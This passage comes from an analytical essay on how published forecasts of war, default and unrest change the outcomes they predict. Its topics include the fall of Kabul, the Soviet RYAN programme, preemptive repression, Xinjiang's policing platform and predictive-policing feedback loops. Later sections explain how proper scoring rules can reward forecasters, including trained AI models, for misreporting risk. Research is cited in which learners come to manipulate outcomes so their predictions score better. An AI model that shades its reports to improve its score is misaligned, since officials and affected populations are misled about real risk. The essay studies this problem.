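Even if acting on a warning rarely starts a war, the harm matters because most warnings are false. Suppose 100 wars are coming, and forecasters issue 12 warnings for each war they correctly predict. At the invented rates above, they issue 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones. Officials act on a fifth of each, or 18 correct warnings and 198 false ones, and prevent 4.5 wars. If acting on a false warning starts a war 1% of the time, officials cause about two wars, and at 2.3% they cause as many as they prevent.

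The American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 damaged Ukraine's economy but probably did not make the invasion more likely. A forecast about the loyalty of a government's own soldiers is more dangerous, because the soldiers may read it.

### Kabul, 2021

In June 2021 newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies thought the Afghan government could fall within six months of the American withdrawal. By August 11 officials were telling reporters that Kabul might fall within 90 days. The next day the United States announced that it was sending 3,000 troops to help reduce its embassy staff. The Taliban entered Kabul on August 15.

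These reports could have hastened the collapse. A soldier who expects his government to lose has little reason to die for it, and a governor who expects to lose can get better terms by surrendering early. President Biden said on August 16 that Afghan leaders had discouraged a mass evacuation because they feared it would trigger "a crisis of confidence".

Official inquiries give more weight to other causes. In 2022 the US government's inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction found that the most important factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces was the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors, which the United States had agreed with the Taliban in 2020 and Biden confirmed in April 2021. The withdrawal destroyed morale among Afghan soldiers, who had relied on American air support, and the army could not keep its own aircraft flying without contractors.

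The order of events also suggests that the August forecasts had a limited effect. The first provincial capital fell on August 6, before officials gave the 90-day estimate, and other cities soon followed. Without the published assessments, the government would very probably still have fallen, perhaps a few days or weeks later. There is strong evidence that Afghans' expectations mattered, but only weak evidence that American forecasts changed them. Soldiers could see for themselves that the Americans were leaving and that other units were giving up.

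After the fall, many people claimed that it had been predictable. Gleditsch (2022) points out in *One without the Other?* that such claims mean little unless people made the prediction beforehand. Officials' advance assessments overestimated how long the government would last. If publishing them sped up the collapse, it made the forecast of a collapse more accurate but the forecast of its date less accurate.

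Fear of causing a panic also did harm in Afghanistan in 2021. The State Department's own review, released in 2023, found that senior officials had not paid enough attention to worst-case scenarios or how quickly they might happen. A government that delays an evacuation to avoid alarming its ally may have to carry it out in a few chaotic days, as the United States did.

### The Soviet RYAN programme

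In 1981 the KGB began a worldwide search for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It called the programme RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet officials also had a computer model to help them judge when an attack might be likely. The best public description comes from a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House.

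The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors into a measure of Soviet strength, with American strength set at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike if it scored at least 60, but by 1984 its score had fallen to 45. Soviet leaders could take a low score to mean that the Americans would be more tempted to attack, though the score was not a probability.

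The search for evidence added to the alarm. KGB officers abroad had orders to look for signs of an attack, such as unusual activity at government buildings at night. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported suspicious details anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then saw the reports as a reason to worry and asked for more.

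This cycle could raise the Soviet estimate of the danger without changing the danger itself. Soviet fear could make war more likely only by affecting what the armed forces did. In November 1983 NATO practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, advised against raising the alert level of US forces in response. If his superiors had raised it, Soviet officers would have had real military preparations to report.

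The advisory board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". But American intelligence agencies had judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. Historians still argue about how close the two sides came to war.

Soviet leaders would have been afraid even without RYAN, because the United States was rapidly building up its forces and in late 1983 began to deploy missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. There is reasonable evidence that the programme increased their fear, although some of that evidence depends on Gordievsky's account. The evidence that the programme brought war closer is weak and disputed, and it is unclear how much influence the computer's score had compared with the agents' reports.

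The alarm may have reduced the danger in the end. Gordievsky told the British about it, and they told the Americans. Ronald Reagan later wrote that he had been surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were afraid of the United States. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about relations with Moscow, though he had other reasons to want better relations, including an election that year.

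## Do forecasts of unrest lead governments to repress?

Governments often arrest opponents and close public squares because they expect unrest. Researchers have fairly good evidence of this, but none has measured how much a published instability forecast adds to what a government already expects. Early repression can either stop the unrest or provoke it.

### The reader with the most at stake

A foreign ministry that fails to foresee a neighbour's collapse loses money and influence, but the neighbour's own rulers may lose their office, their wealth or their lives. They also command the police, so they can respond to a forecast of unrest with repression. If a risk map shows a 40% chance of riots over bread prices in one province, the interior minister can use it to decide whom to arrest, just as an aid agency can use it to decide where to send flour.

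*Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) models the minister's choice much as Mueller and Rauh modelled the choice to send mediators. Blocking a protest has a cost, for example when police have to close a business district. The government blocks a protest if the probability that it will happen exceeds the cost of blocking it divided by the loss the government expects if it goes ahead. If blocking costs the equivalent of $1 million and a protest would cost $5 million, the threshold is 20%. Rulers who fear a revolution might put the loss at $50 million, which lowers the threshold to 2%. At a risk just above 2%, about 49 of every 50 crackdowns would hit places where nobody was going to protest.

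An early warning also lets a government choose a less visible kind of repression. In March 2011 the authorities in Zimbabwe heard that the opposition planned to march, so they sent out riot police and arrested organisers. No march took place, and the United States only expressed concern. In August 2018, after a disputed election, Zimbabwean soldiers fired on crowds, and the United States responded with new sanctions. Andirin and colleagues found that in other countries too, sanctions tended to follow violence against protesters but not the prevention of protests.

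### Repression before protest

Governments watch for some of the same danger signs as forecasters. Danneman and Ritter (2014), in *Contagious Rebellion and Preemptive Repression*, found that states violate human rights more when there is more civil war nearby. War in neighbouring countries is also one of the four inputs to the task force's model. A government may therefore crack down before anyone shows it a forecast. However, wars also send fighters and refugees across borders, so some of this repression may be a response to trouble that has already arrived.

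Anniversaries provide a cleaner test because they do not themselves bring fighters. Truex (2019), in *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*, studied detentions of Chinese dissidents from 1998 to 2014. More than 20% of the detentions appeared to result from events that could bring protesters together, such as politically sensitive anniversaries. These detentions tended to be shorter and less formal than others, which suggests that police released people once the date had passed. This is strong evidence that expecting protest leads to detentions, even when the forecast is based only on the calendar.

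Preventing protests also distorts the data that researchers use. Suppose warning signs appear on 100 days, and protests would follow on 60 of them, but police prevent 50. A researcher who counts only the ten that occurred will conclude that the signs mean a 10% risk. Those ten protests are also unusual, because only the most determined groups got past the police.

Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, tried to correct for this by using rainfall, which keeps some protesters at home but should not change the orders police receive. They studied 1,159 African provinces from 1990 to 2012. In a simple comparison, each additional protest, riot or strike in a province on a given day was associated with 0.23 more cases of repression. When they used only the variation in dissent that rainfall could explain, the figure was 0.27 in democracies and 0.01, indistinguishable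 from zero, in other countries. They argue that this is because undemocratic governments have already stopped the groups they can, and have no standard response to the rest.

That explanation is plausible, but Ritter and Conrad did not observe preventive repression directly. They assumed that it is more common where democracy is weak. They also applied the method to the United States and got a figure of 0.40, but their main measure of rainfall there was associated with slightly more dissent, and their argument depends on it being associated with less.

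Andirin and colleagues used this problem to measure prevention. If a government blocks every protest it sees coming, only unexpected protests will happen. They checked whether Crisis24, a risk consultancy, had warned its clients about protests in advance, and counted a month without any protest it had warned about as a sign of preventive repression. By this measure, Thailand still prevented protests at times after formally ending martial law in April 2015. Across countries, prevention increased when higher export prices gave governments more money, but violence against protesters did not.

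Suppose a government represses whenever it believes the chance of protest is above 20%, and its police always prevent the protest. A forecast above 20% then cannot be accurate once the government believes it, because the forecast leads to the repression that stops the protest. Such a forecast is self-defeating, but people jailed as a result may not consider it a successful warning.

### Facial recognition and the Xinjiang police platform

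Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined in *AI-tocracy* whether unrest leads Chinese officials to buy facial-recognition systems, and whether these systems then reduce unrest. They combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government contracts. When a prefecture (a large administrative district) had about 18 more such events in a quarter, its police and other security agencies signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. The effect was larger when the researchers looked only at unrest they could attribute to local weather.

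One study tested whether facial recognition reduced unrest by looking at weather in which people were more likely to protest. Such weather increased unrest less in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more of the technology. When those purchases were higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much prefectures typically differed, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no such effect, which makes it less likely that well-run prefectures simply had both more technology and less unrest.

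The evidence that technology purchases follow unrest is stronger than the evidence that they reduce it. The reduction was only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis, and security agencies that bought more technology may also have become more repressive in other ways. The unrest data are also questionable. They come from GDELT, a project that extracts events from news reports. Beraja and colleagues found similar totals in another source, but Andirin and colleagues found that GDELT had captured none of the Chinese protests that an expert database recorded over two years.

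Most of the purchases came after unrest. Officials may have expected more, since unrest in one quarter made it more likely in the next, but the study does not show that they acted on a forecast.

Police in Xinjiang have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick out individuals to investigate. It collects information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app that connects to the platform and reported in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) that the app treated ordinary behaviour as suspicious, such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. The organisation later obtained a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees, many of whom the platform had flagged.

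According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. This is the clearest documented case of officials detaining people on a large scale because software flagged them as a risk. Many of the software's rules were simple, and its accuracy can't be judged from this case because nobody could find out what the detainees would have done if police had left them alone.

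Chinese leaders also want earlier warnings of dissent elsewhere. Radio Free Asia's *China to Tighten Political Security Operations Targeting 'Potential' Dissent* describes a 2020 policy that emphasised "predicting risks". More recent evidence mostly concerns plans. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for finding calls to protest on Western social media. The users said the tool sent reports to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI described another user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help designing a "warning model" for travel by Uyghurs and others whom police considered high-risk. Neither report showed that police had arrested anyone because of such a tool.

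### How police records can confirm a forecast

Police find more incidents in places where they look for them. If a model then uses their records to select where they look next, it can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Suppose a police force has 100 officers and two districts, and political incidents are 50% more common in district A than in district B. Each officer records three incidents a month if posted to A, or two if posted to B. The force starts with 50 officers in each district. Each month after that, it divides the officers according to each district's share of the previous month's records.

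| Month | Officers in A | Officers in B | Incidents recorded in A | Incidents recorded in B | A's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 3 | 69 | 31 | 207 | 62 | 77% |
| 4 | 77 | 23 | 231 | 46 | 83% |
| 5 | 83 | 17 | 249 | 34 | 88% |

District A actually has 60% of the incidents, so the records were right in the first month and became less accurate after that. Each month A looks worse than the model predicted, and eventually nearly every officer is there, even though only the number of police has changed in either district.

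Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that a similar model eventually sends all patrols to one of two areas, even if their crime rates are as close as 10% and 11%. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on the early records and chance. Including crimes that residents report reduces the error but does not remove it. Political police would get less of this correction, because burglary victims call the police but few people who attend dissident meetings report them.

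Dividing the incidents by the number of officers corrects for where the officers were. In month 3, this gives three incidents per officer in A and two in B, which restores the 60% share. Ensign and colleagues get the same result by discarding records at random. If 90% of patrols go to A, their method discards 90% of the incidents that patrols find there and 10% of those found in B. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crimes will happen, discarding records this way kept the predictions close to the correct ratio, though they still varied a lot. Both corrections may fail if officers are more likely to notice or record the same behaviour in one district than in the other.

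Their work built on a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They compared its output with an estimate, based on health surveys, of where drug users lived. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, it focused even more on the places it had already picked.

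Critics of the simulation objected that people do not always use drugs at home and that PredPol does not predict drug crime. Lum replied that the feedback did not depend on either point, in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights group where she worked. She is right about the mechanism, but a simulation cannot show how strong the feedback is in a real city.

Later studies of real police forces are less conclusive. The Markup (2021) examined millions of PredPol predictions and found that they fell most heavily on poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods, which could happen without a feedback loop. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. Two of the three researchers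 had helped to found PredPol. The algorithm and the analysts both relied on police records, so the trial could not detect a bias they shared.

Chicago's police used an algorithm to list people at high risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or attacker. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports that an officer came unannounced to the home of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the list with no record of violence, and warned him not to commit crimes. The list apparently changed what the police did without making anyone safer. A RAND evaluation of an early version, also from 2016, found that people on it were no more likely to be shot than similar people who were not, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

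### Does repression stop unrest or provoke it?

There is good evidence for both effects. Russian forces shelled some villages in Chechnya in a nearly random pattern. Jason Lyall (2009) found that insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to similar villages that the Russians had not shelled.

The United States got the opposite result in Vietnam, where a computer program combined answers to 169 questions into a security score for each hamlet. The program rounded the scores, and planners used the rounded ratings to help decide where to bomb. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin (2018) compared hamlets just above and just below the rounding points, which were almost equally secure but received different amounts of bombing. An average amount of bombing made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a communist guerrilla squad. The bombing also lowered later security scores,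 which made further bombing more likely.

This may be the best evidence that a risk score can lead to repression that makes the score come true, because rounding makes it possible to separate the effect of the rating from the effect of the danger it measured. But the score measured current security and was not a forecast, and bombing a village is very different from arresting protest organisers.

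Zhukov (2023) offers an explanation for these conflicting results. Using data from Chechnya and from conflicts in 71 countries, he argues that repression increases opposition activity at low and moderate levels but reduces it once violence is so severe that rebels can no longer recruit. Governments can reduce the violence they need, but only by making people less free and themselves less accountable. They also have to keep the police state in place afterwards, or the opposition may return.

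Backlash also depends on what the public sees. In a survey experiment reported in *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu found that charging a dissident with a nonpolitical crime made people think less of the dissident and less willing to protest on the dissident's behalf, but survey answers may not predict who would join a real protest. A government that learns of a threat early has more time to prepare such charges.

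The opposition's motives could matter too. *Rebel Motivations and Repression* (Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that repression has less effect on rebels who want material rewards. Repression drives some of them away, but the rest can then expect a larger share of the rewards if they win.

Repression can go badly wrong, as it did in Syria in 2011. In March, security forces in the city of Deraa arrested and tortured boys for writing anti-government graffiti, then shot at people who protested about it. Demonstrations spread, and within a year the country was at war. *Civilian Victimization and Ethnic Civil War* (Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues, 2019) uses Syria as an example of state violence that provokes rebellion. It is hard to know how much of the war to blame on the crackdown, because uprisings had already toppled the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt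 that year.

Protests may grow after a crackdown because anger brings out new people, or because the crackdown convinces them that the government is weak. Sun, Tyson and Ritter (2024) show in a theoretical model that different mechanisms can produce the same backlash, so even a clear backlash may not reveal its cause. The cause matters for forecasting because a government that hides its repression might reduce public anger but would not necessarily look any stronger.

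China has kept most protests small for decades, but its methods sometimes fail. In November 2022 people in many cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions and for a time overwhelmed the censors. The government quietly detained some participants and within weeks dropped most of the restrictions. Protests still occur, but the authorities quickly repress them, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *Xi regime targets activists, journalists, ethnic minorities, foreign critics and underground churches* (2026).

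### What a published forecast could add

Most of these studies are about unrest that governments expected on their own, or about surveillance of individuals and neighbourhoods. None tests whether a forecast of instability from VIEWS, CAST or a language model makes a government more repressive.

A forecast will matter most when it moves a government across its threshold for action. Suppose a government blocks protests when it puts the risk of unrest above 20%, and its own estimate is 15%. If it gives a published forecast of 40% a weight of one third, its estimate rises to about 23% and it blocks the protests. With an initial estimate of 30% it would have acted anyway, and with an initial estimate of 5% it would still do nothing. Secret police usually know more about their own country than foreign forecasters do, so they may give the forecast much less weight than one third.

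The risk of repression also depends on how detailed the forecast is. An annual probability that a state will collapse is little help to an officer deciding whom to arrest. A forecast for one province and one month is more useful for closing roads or cutting off the internet, and CAST already publishes forecasts by province. Limiting who receives such details could reduce this risk. The opposition may also learn from detailed forecasts that the police are coming, and start planning in secret.

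Researchers could test whether forecasts lead to repression in the same way as Dell and Querubin. If a forecaster issues a public alert whenever the risk of unrest passes 20%, researchers could compare arrests in provinces at 19% and 21%. The underlying danger would be almost the same, so a jump in arrests would probably be due to the alert.

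## Why can good scores reward bad forecasts?

When readers act on a forecast, proper scoring rules no longer guarantee that forecasters get their best score by being honest. A forecaster can then often score better by reporting a number that will turn out to be wrong.

Agencies use scores to decide which analysts to trust, and AI companies use them to train forecasting models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of a language model on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each copy with a different scoring rule. All five then had better Brier scores on new questions than the original model. The copy trained on the Brier score did best, with 0.165 against the original's 0.186.

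### When the forecast has no effect

Under a proper scoring rule, no report gets a better expected score than the true chance of the event, and under a strictly proper one every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. Let q be the true chance and p the report. The score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so the expected score is

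q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the squared error of the report. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and falls to zero as the chance approaches 0% or 100%. A forecaster who cannot affect the event cannot change the second term, and so can improve the expected score only by bringing p closer to q. If the true risk is 30%, a report of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, while a report of 20% gets 0.22 and a report of 50% gets 0.25.

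In a 1956 paper on scoring rules, John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that most later work makes the same assumption, usually without mentioning it.

### When the risk depends on the report

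If readers react, the true chance is f(p) instead of a fixed q, and the expected score becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The report now affects both terms. A forecaster can get a better score by accepting some error in the first term if the report also makes the event more predictable, which lowers the second term.

Suppose a country's lenders react mildly to forecasts of default, so that the risk of default after a forecast of p is f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p. The honest forecast is the fixed point, 30%, because the risk is 30% once lenders have read it. But the expected score simplifies to 0.5p² − 0.2p + 0.225, which is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 20%. In a second country, lenders react just as mildly but the starting risk is higher, with f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p. The honest forecast there is 70%, but a forecast of 80% gets the best expected score.

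| Country and report | True risk after the report | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer country, honest 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Safer country, best-scoring 20% | 27.5% | 0.006 | 0.199 | 0.205 |
| Riskier country, honest 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Riskier country, best-scoring 80% | 72.5% | 0.006 | 0.199 | 0.205 |

The dishonest report improves the score by the same amount in both countries, but in every 1,000 such cases it leads to 25 fewer defaults in the safer country and 25 more in the riskier one.

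Stronger reactions to a forecast make the distortion larger. In the earlier example of a country with nervous lenders, each point of forecast adds half a point of risk. The honest forecast is 20%, but a forecast of 0% gets the best score, even though the true risk is then 10%.

Self-defeating forecasts have the same problem, though it is slight in the example with helpful neighbours. The honest report there is 40%, but the best-scoring report is 42.5%, which draws in slightly more help and cuts the risk to 38.8%. In all these examples, the best-scoring report moves the risk away from 50%.

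This is a problem for forecasts of rare events. With the mild lenders' slope of 0.25, a forecaster scores best by reporting 0% for every country whose honest forecast is below about 17%. Most countries are well below that in most years, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would report no risk for nearly all of them, and officials could no longer see which of them was most in danger. Even with a slope of 0.02, the best-scoring report would be 0% for any country whose honest forecast is below about 1%.

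### Calm and collapse

In the run on a state, the three forecasts that match the risk of collapse once published are 10%, 60% and 90%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the 10% and 90% forecasts score equally well, even though the country probably stays calm after the first and probably collapses after the second.

The 10% and 90% forecasts tie only because they happen to be equally far from 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under any strictly proper rule, the best-scoring fixed point for a yes-or-no event is either the lowest or the highest. If the highest had been 95% instead of 90%, its expected score would have been 0.048, and the forecast that made collapse likely would have had the best Brier score.

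In the original example, a forecaster who does not need to be honest gets the best expected score by announcing that the government is certain to default. A report of 100% raises the risk of default to 94.6% and has an expected score of 0.054. The best low report, about 3%, has a worse expected score of 0.078.

### A warning that brings help

Suppose a country has an 80% risk of civil war, but a report of 60% or more triggers aid that cuts the risk to 20%. If analysts report 59%, no aid arrives and their expected score is 0.21² + 0.16, or about 0.20 (lower is better). If they report 60%, aid arrives and their expected score is 0.40² + 0.16 = 0.32. Reporting 80%, the true risk without aid, gives the worst expected score of the three, 0.52. Analysts therefore score better by staying just below the threshold, even though aid to 100 such countries would cut the expected number of wars from 80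 to 20.

Unpredictability adds 0.16 to the score with or without aid, so it doesn't explain this result. The warning scores badly because any report high enough to bring aid is at least 40 percentage points too high once the aid has lowered the risk. More effective aid makes the warning's score worse. If the aid removed the risk completely, the 60% report would score 0.36.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives a similar example from an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, so these patients do not get the care.

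Which mistake the score rewards depends on the threshold. If aid started at 40% instead of 60%, a 40% report would bring aid and score 0.20, while the best report below the threshold would score 0.32. Under the Brier score, the rewarded mistake changes when the threshold crosses 50%, provided the threshold lies between the risk with aid and the risk without it.

The thresholds recommended using Mueller and Rauh's cost model were much lower, at about 5% and 20%. Low thresholds create an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a country gets aid if its forecast risk is at least 20%, and aid would cut its actual risk from 15% to 5%. An honest forecast of 15% brings no aid and scores about 0.13, while an inflated forecast of 20% brings aid and gets a better score of 0.07. The aid may do some good, but the ministry would have relied on a false number to decide that the country needed it.

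### How general the problem is

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that switching to another strictly proper scoring rule does not solve the problem. For any such rule, and any honest forecast between 0% and 100%, there is a way readers could respond to forecasts that would make some other report score better. This can happen even when readers dampen the effect of the forecast, so that only one honest report exists.

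They also showed that these are not rare exceptions. If nature picked a smooth response function at random from a broad class, the chance that the best-scoring report was also a fixed point would be zero, leaving aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%. The reason is easiest to see for the Brier score. At the best-scoring report,

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. The left side is the error. It is zero only if the slope is zero at that point or the report happens to be 50%.

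The same equation limits the error of the best-scoring report. If one extra point of forecast never moves the risk by more than L points, the error is at most L times the report's distance from 50%. With the mild lenders' slope of 0.25, the error is at most 12.5 points, and a best-scoring report of 20% is off by 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points. If officials mostly ignore forecasts and the slope is only 0.05, the limit is 2.5 points, which is small compared with the other errors in forecasts of war. There is no such limit when readers act at a threshold, because the slope there is infinite.

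Some proper rules do better than others. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. At a slope of 0.25, its limit is 5.6 points, less than half the Brier score's. In the safer of the two countries with mild lenders, the best-scoring report is about 23% under the logarithmic score and 20% under the Brier score. The best-scoring report is often 0% under the Brier score, but never under the logarithmic score.

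For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found proper rules that make the error as small as desired, provided L has a known limit. Under these rules, the penalty for a misstatement rises exponentially with the probability. To keep the error to one point at a slope of 0.25, a rule of this type has to penalize a small misstatement about 22,000 times as heavily when the risk is 70% as when it is 30%. The researchers remark that nobody would pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one part of the scale and a few cents in another. An AI model trained on such a rule might learn very little about the part of the scale where penalties are small. The researchers also proved that every rule that achieves the same accuracy has this defect.

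With three or more possible outcomes, such as peace, a coup and a civil war, no rule, even an impractical one, can make the error arbitrarily small. For small slopes, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to the slope. But the lower bound in the proof is only about 1.3% of the slope, so the error in practice could be negligible or much larger.

Their simulations give a better idea of typical errors. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions for events with five possible outcomes and found the report with the best Brier score for each. They stopped 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average inaccuracy was 0.100, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven would give about the same figure. The inaccuracy was between 0.042 and 0.138 in the middle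 half of the runs.

These errors are large enough to matter to a ministry, but the simulated forecasts were very influential. On average, a change in the report could move the true probabilities by up to 0.56 times as much. Few forecasts of instability are likely to have that much effect, though a trusted warning about a government that depends on short-term loans might.

### Paying forecasters differently

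Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asked whether audits could keep forecasters honest. He studied two models. In one, the risk moves towards the forecast, as it does with the mild lenders. In the other, an extreme forecast moves the risk back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters don't vote because a forecast shows certain victory. In both models a forecaster earns a proper score but is penalised if an audit finds a misreport, and larger misreports are more likely to be found.

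Proper scores fail in both models, however large the penalty. For the Brier score and the drift model, Chan derived the best report exactly:

r + α(2r − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α),

where r is the honest forecast, α is the slope and k is the strength of the audit. The formula holds if k is greater than 4α − 2 and the result lies between 0 and 1. With r = 30%, α = 0.25 and no audit, it gives the 20% in the table above. Raising k to 9 brings the best report up to 29%. At that strength, reporting 20% would cost an expected 0.045 in penalties to gain 0.005 in score. A forecaster still shades the report by one point, because the expected penalty for a very small lie is close to zero.

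Chan proposes paying forecasters a fixed salary, however accurate their forecasts turn out to be. Forecasters then have nothing to gain from their choice of report except a lower risk of failing the audit, and honest reporting minimises that risk. Governments already have a similar arrangement with intelligence analysts, whose supervisors can check an assessment against the evidence in the files.

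This approach depends on the auditor recognising an honest forecast, but Chan accepts that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one. Chan also accepts that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. Another weakness is that a fixed salary gives forecasters no reason to work harder to find out the true risk.

Another approach is to keep rewarding accuracy but stop rewarding forecasters for making events predictable. In an online discussion of the theorems, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a reader suspected that some rule outside the usual family would make honesty optimal. Boeken and colleagues describe one that scores only the first term of the expected Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the true risk. Nobody can observe the true risk directly, but two or more outcomes of the same forecast are enough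 to estimate this term without bias.

Suppose analysts forecast a 20% chance of default for each of ten similar governments, and three default. The squared gap between the 30% default rate and the 20% forecast is 0.01. Subtracting a correction for chance, 0.3 × 0.7 / 9 = 0.023, gives an estimate of −0.013. The true squared error cannot be negative, but over many such groups the estimates average to the right value.

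Under this rule, an honest report gets the best score in both countries with mild lenders. The rule is hard to use for coups and civil wars because a country goes through each year only once, and ten countries are a fair substitute for repeating the year only if they share the same risk and their readers react in the same way. The rule also doesn't solve the problem of the aid threshold, where no honest report exists. The squared error alone is 0.04 for a report of 59% and 0.16 for a report of 60%, so analysts would still score better by reporting 59%. In the run on a state, the rule would give all three fixed points the same score.

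### Does the forecaster need to know how readers will react?

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the response function and the person paying does not, which is a strong assumption about politics. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), an analysis of prediction markets, notes that donors, journalists and campaigns respond to market prices, polls and debates at the same time. Nobody has found a reliable way to separate the effect of prices from the effects of polls and debates. An analyst who cannot tell whether lenders left because of a forecast or because of the news cannot calculate which report would score best.

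But forecasters can raise their scores by shading forecasts even with much less knowledge. Suppose analysts think lenders in the safer country are equally likely to react with a slope of 0.25 or to ignore the forecast. If lenders ignore it, the risk will be 30%. Given both possibilities, the analysts' best-scoring report is 26.7%. Uncertainty makes them shade the forecast less, but the honest forecast still does not score best. They need even less knowledge when action depends on a threshold. If a ministry's guidelines say that a 60% forecast triggers a mission, any analyst can work out that a 59% forecast will not trigger one.

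Scoring models on past events removes the incentive to misreport during training. Turtel and colleagues gave their models only information from before a cutoff date and scored them on events that had already happened, so no forecast could change an outcome. Honest forecasts therefore had the best expected score under all five rules. The incentive returns if a company later trains or selects its models on live forecasts that officials have read.

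### Selection without intent

Selection can reward the same bias even if no forecaster knows anything about the response function. If some forecasters happen to bias their reports in a way that raises their scores, and an agency keeps the forecasters with the best scores, the bias will become more common. Hudson lists selection, including economic competition between AI developers, among four ways in which AI systems could come to exploit their influence without anyone training them to do so.

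*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated the effect in a very simple experiment. Learning programs had to predict two random quantities, and the best prediction for each was always zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one quantity made the other stop varying at the next step, which made it easier to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way, by adjusting them to reduce their current error, almost never made such predictions.

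The researchers then trained many programs side by side, still measuring performance by prediction error, and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad prediction, and they did so more often when replacements were more frequent. Selection had favoured programs that changed the world in a way that lowered their prediction error, whether or not they represented that effect internally.

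How quickly selection could do this to political forecasters depends on how much the bias improves their scores. With the mild lenders, shading improves the expected Brier score by only 0.005, and chance moves individual scores far more. An agency would need about 17,000 forecasts from honest analysts and as many from analysts who shade theirs before the gap between the two groups' average scores was twice its standard error. No ministry has that many outcomes, but a company that tests thousands of versions of a model on live questions might.

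The aid threshold is a much greater danger. If each analyst's own report decides whether aid arrives, the gap in Brier score between reporting 59% and 60% there is about 0.12, which exceeds twice its standard error after only four countries for each type of analyst. After a single bad year, a ministry that ranks its country desks by Brier score could therefore promote the analysts who never trigger a mission, even if no one tried to game the score.

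## How can a successful warning be told from a false alarm?

A list of alerts and outcomes is not enough to tell a successful warning from a false alarm. After responding to an alert, a ministry can see whether the crisis happened, but not whether it would have happened without the response. To estimate that, it needs a comparison with similar countries whose alerts never reached officials. Researchers have made such comparisons in schools and hospitals, but nobody appears to have made one for forecasts of coups or civil wars.

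### One record, three explanations

Suppose a ministry issued 20 alerts, each giving an 80% risk of a crisis within a year. Officials responded to all 20, and eight crises followed. At least three different histories could have produced this record. In the table, an alert is false if the country would have stayed calm without the response.

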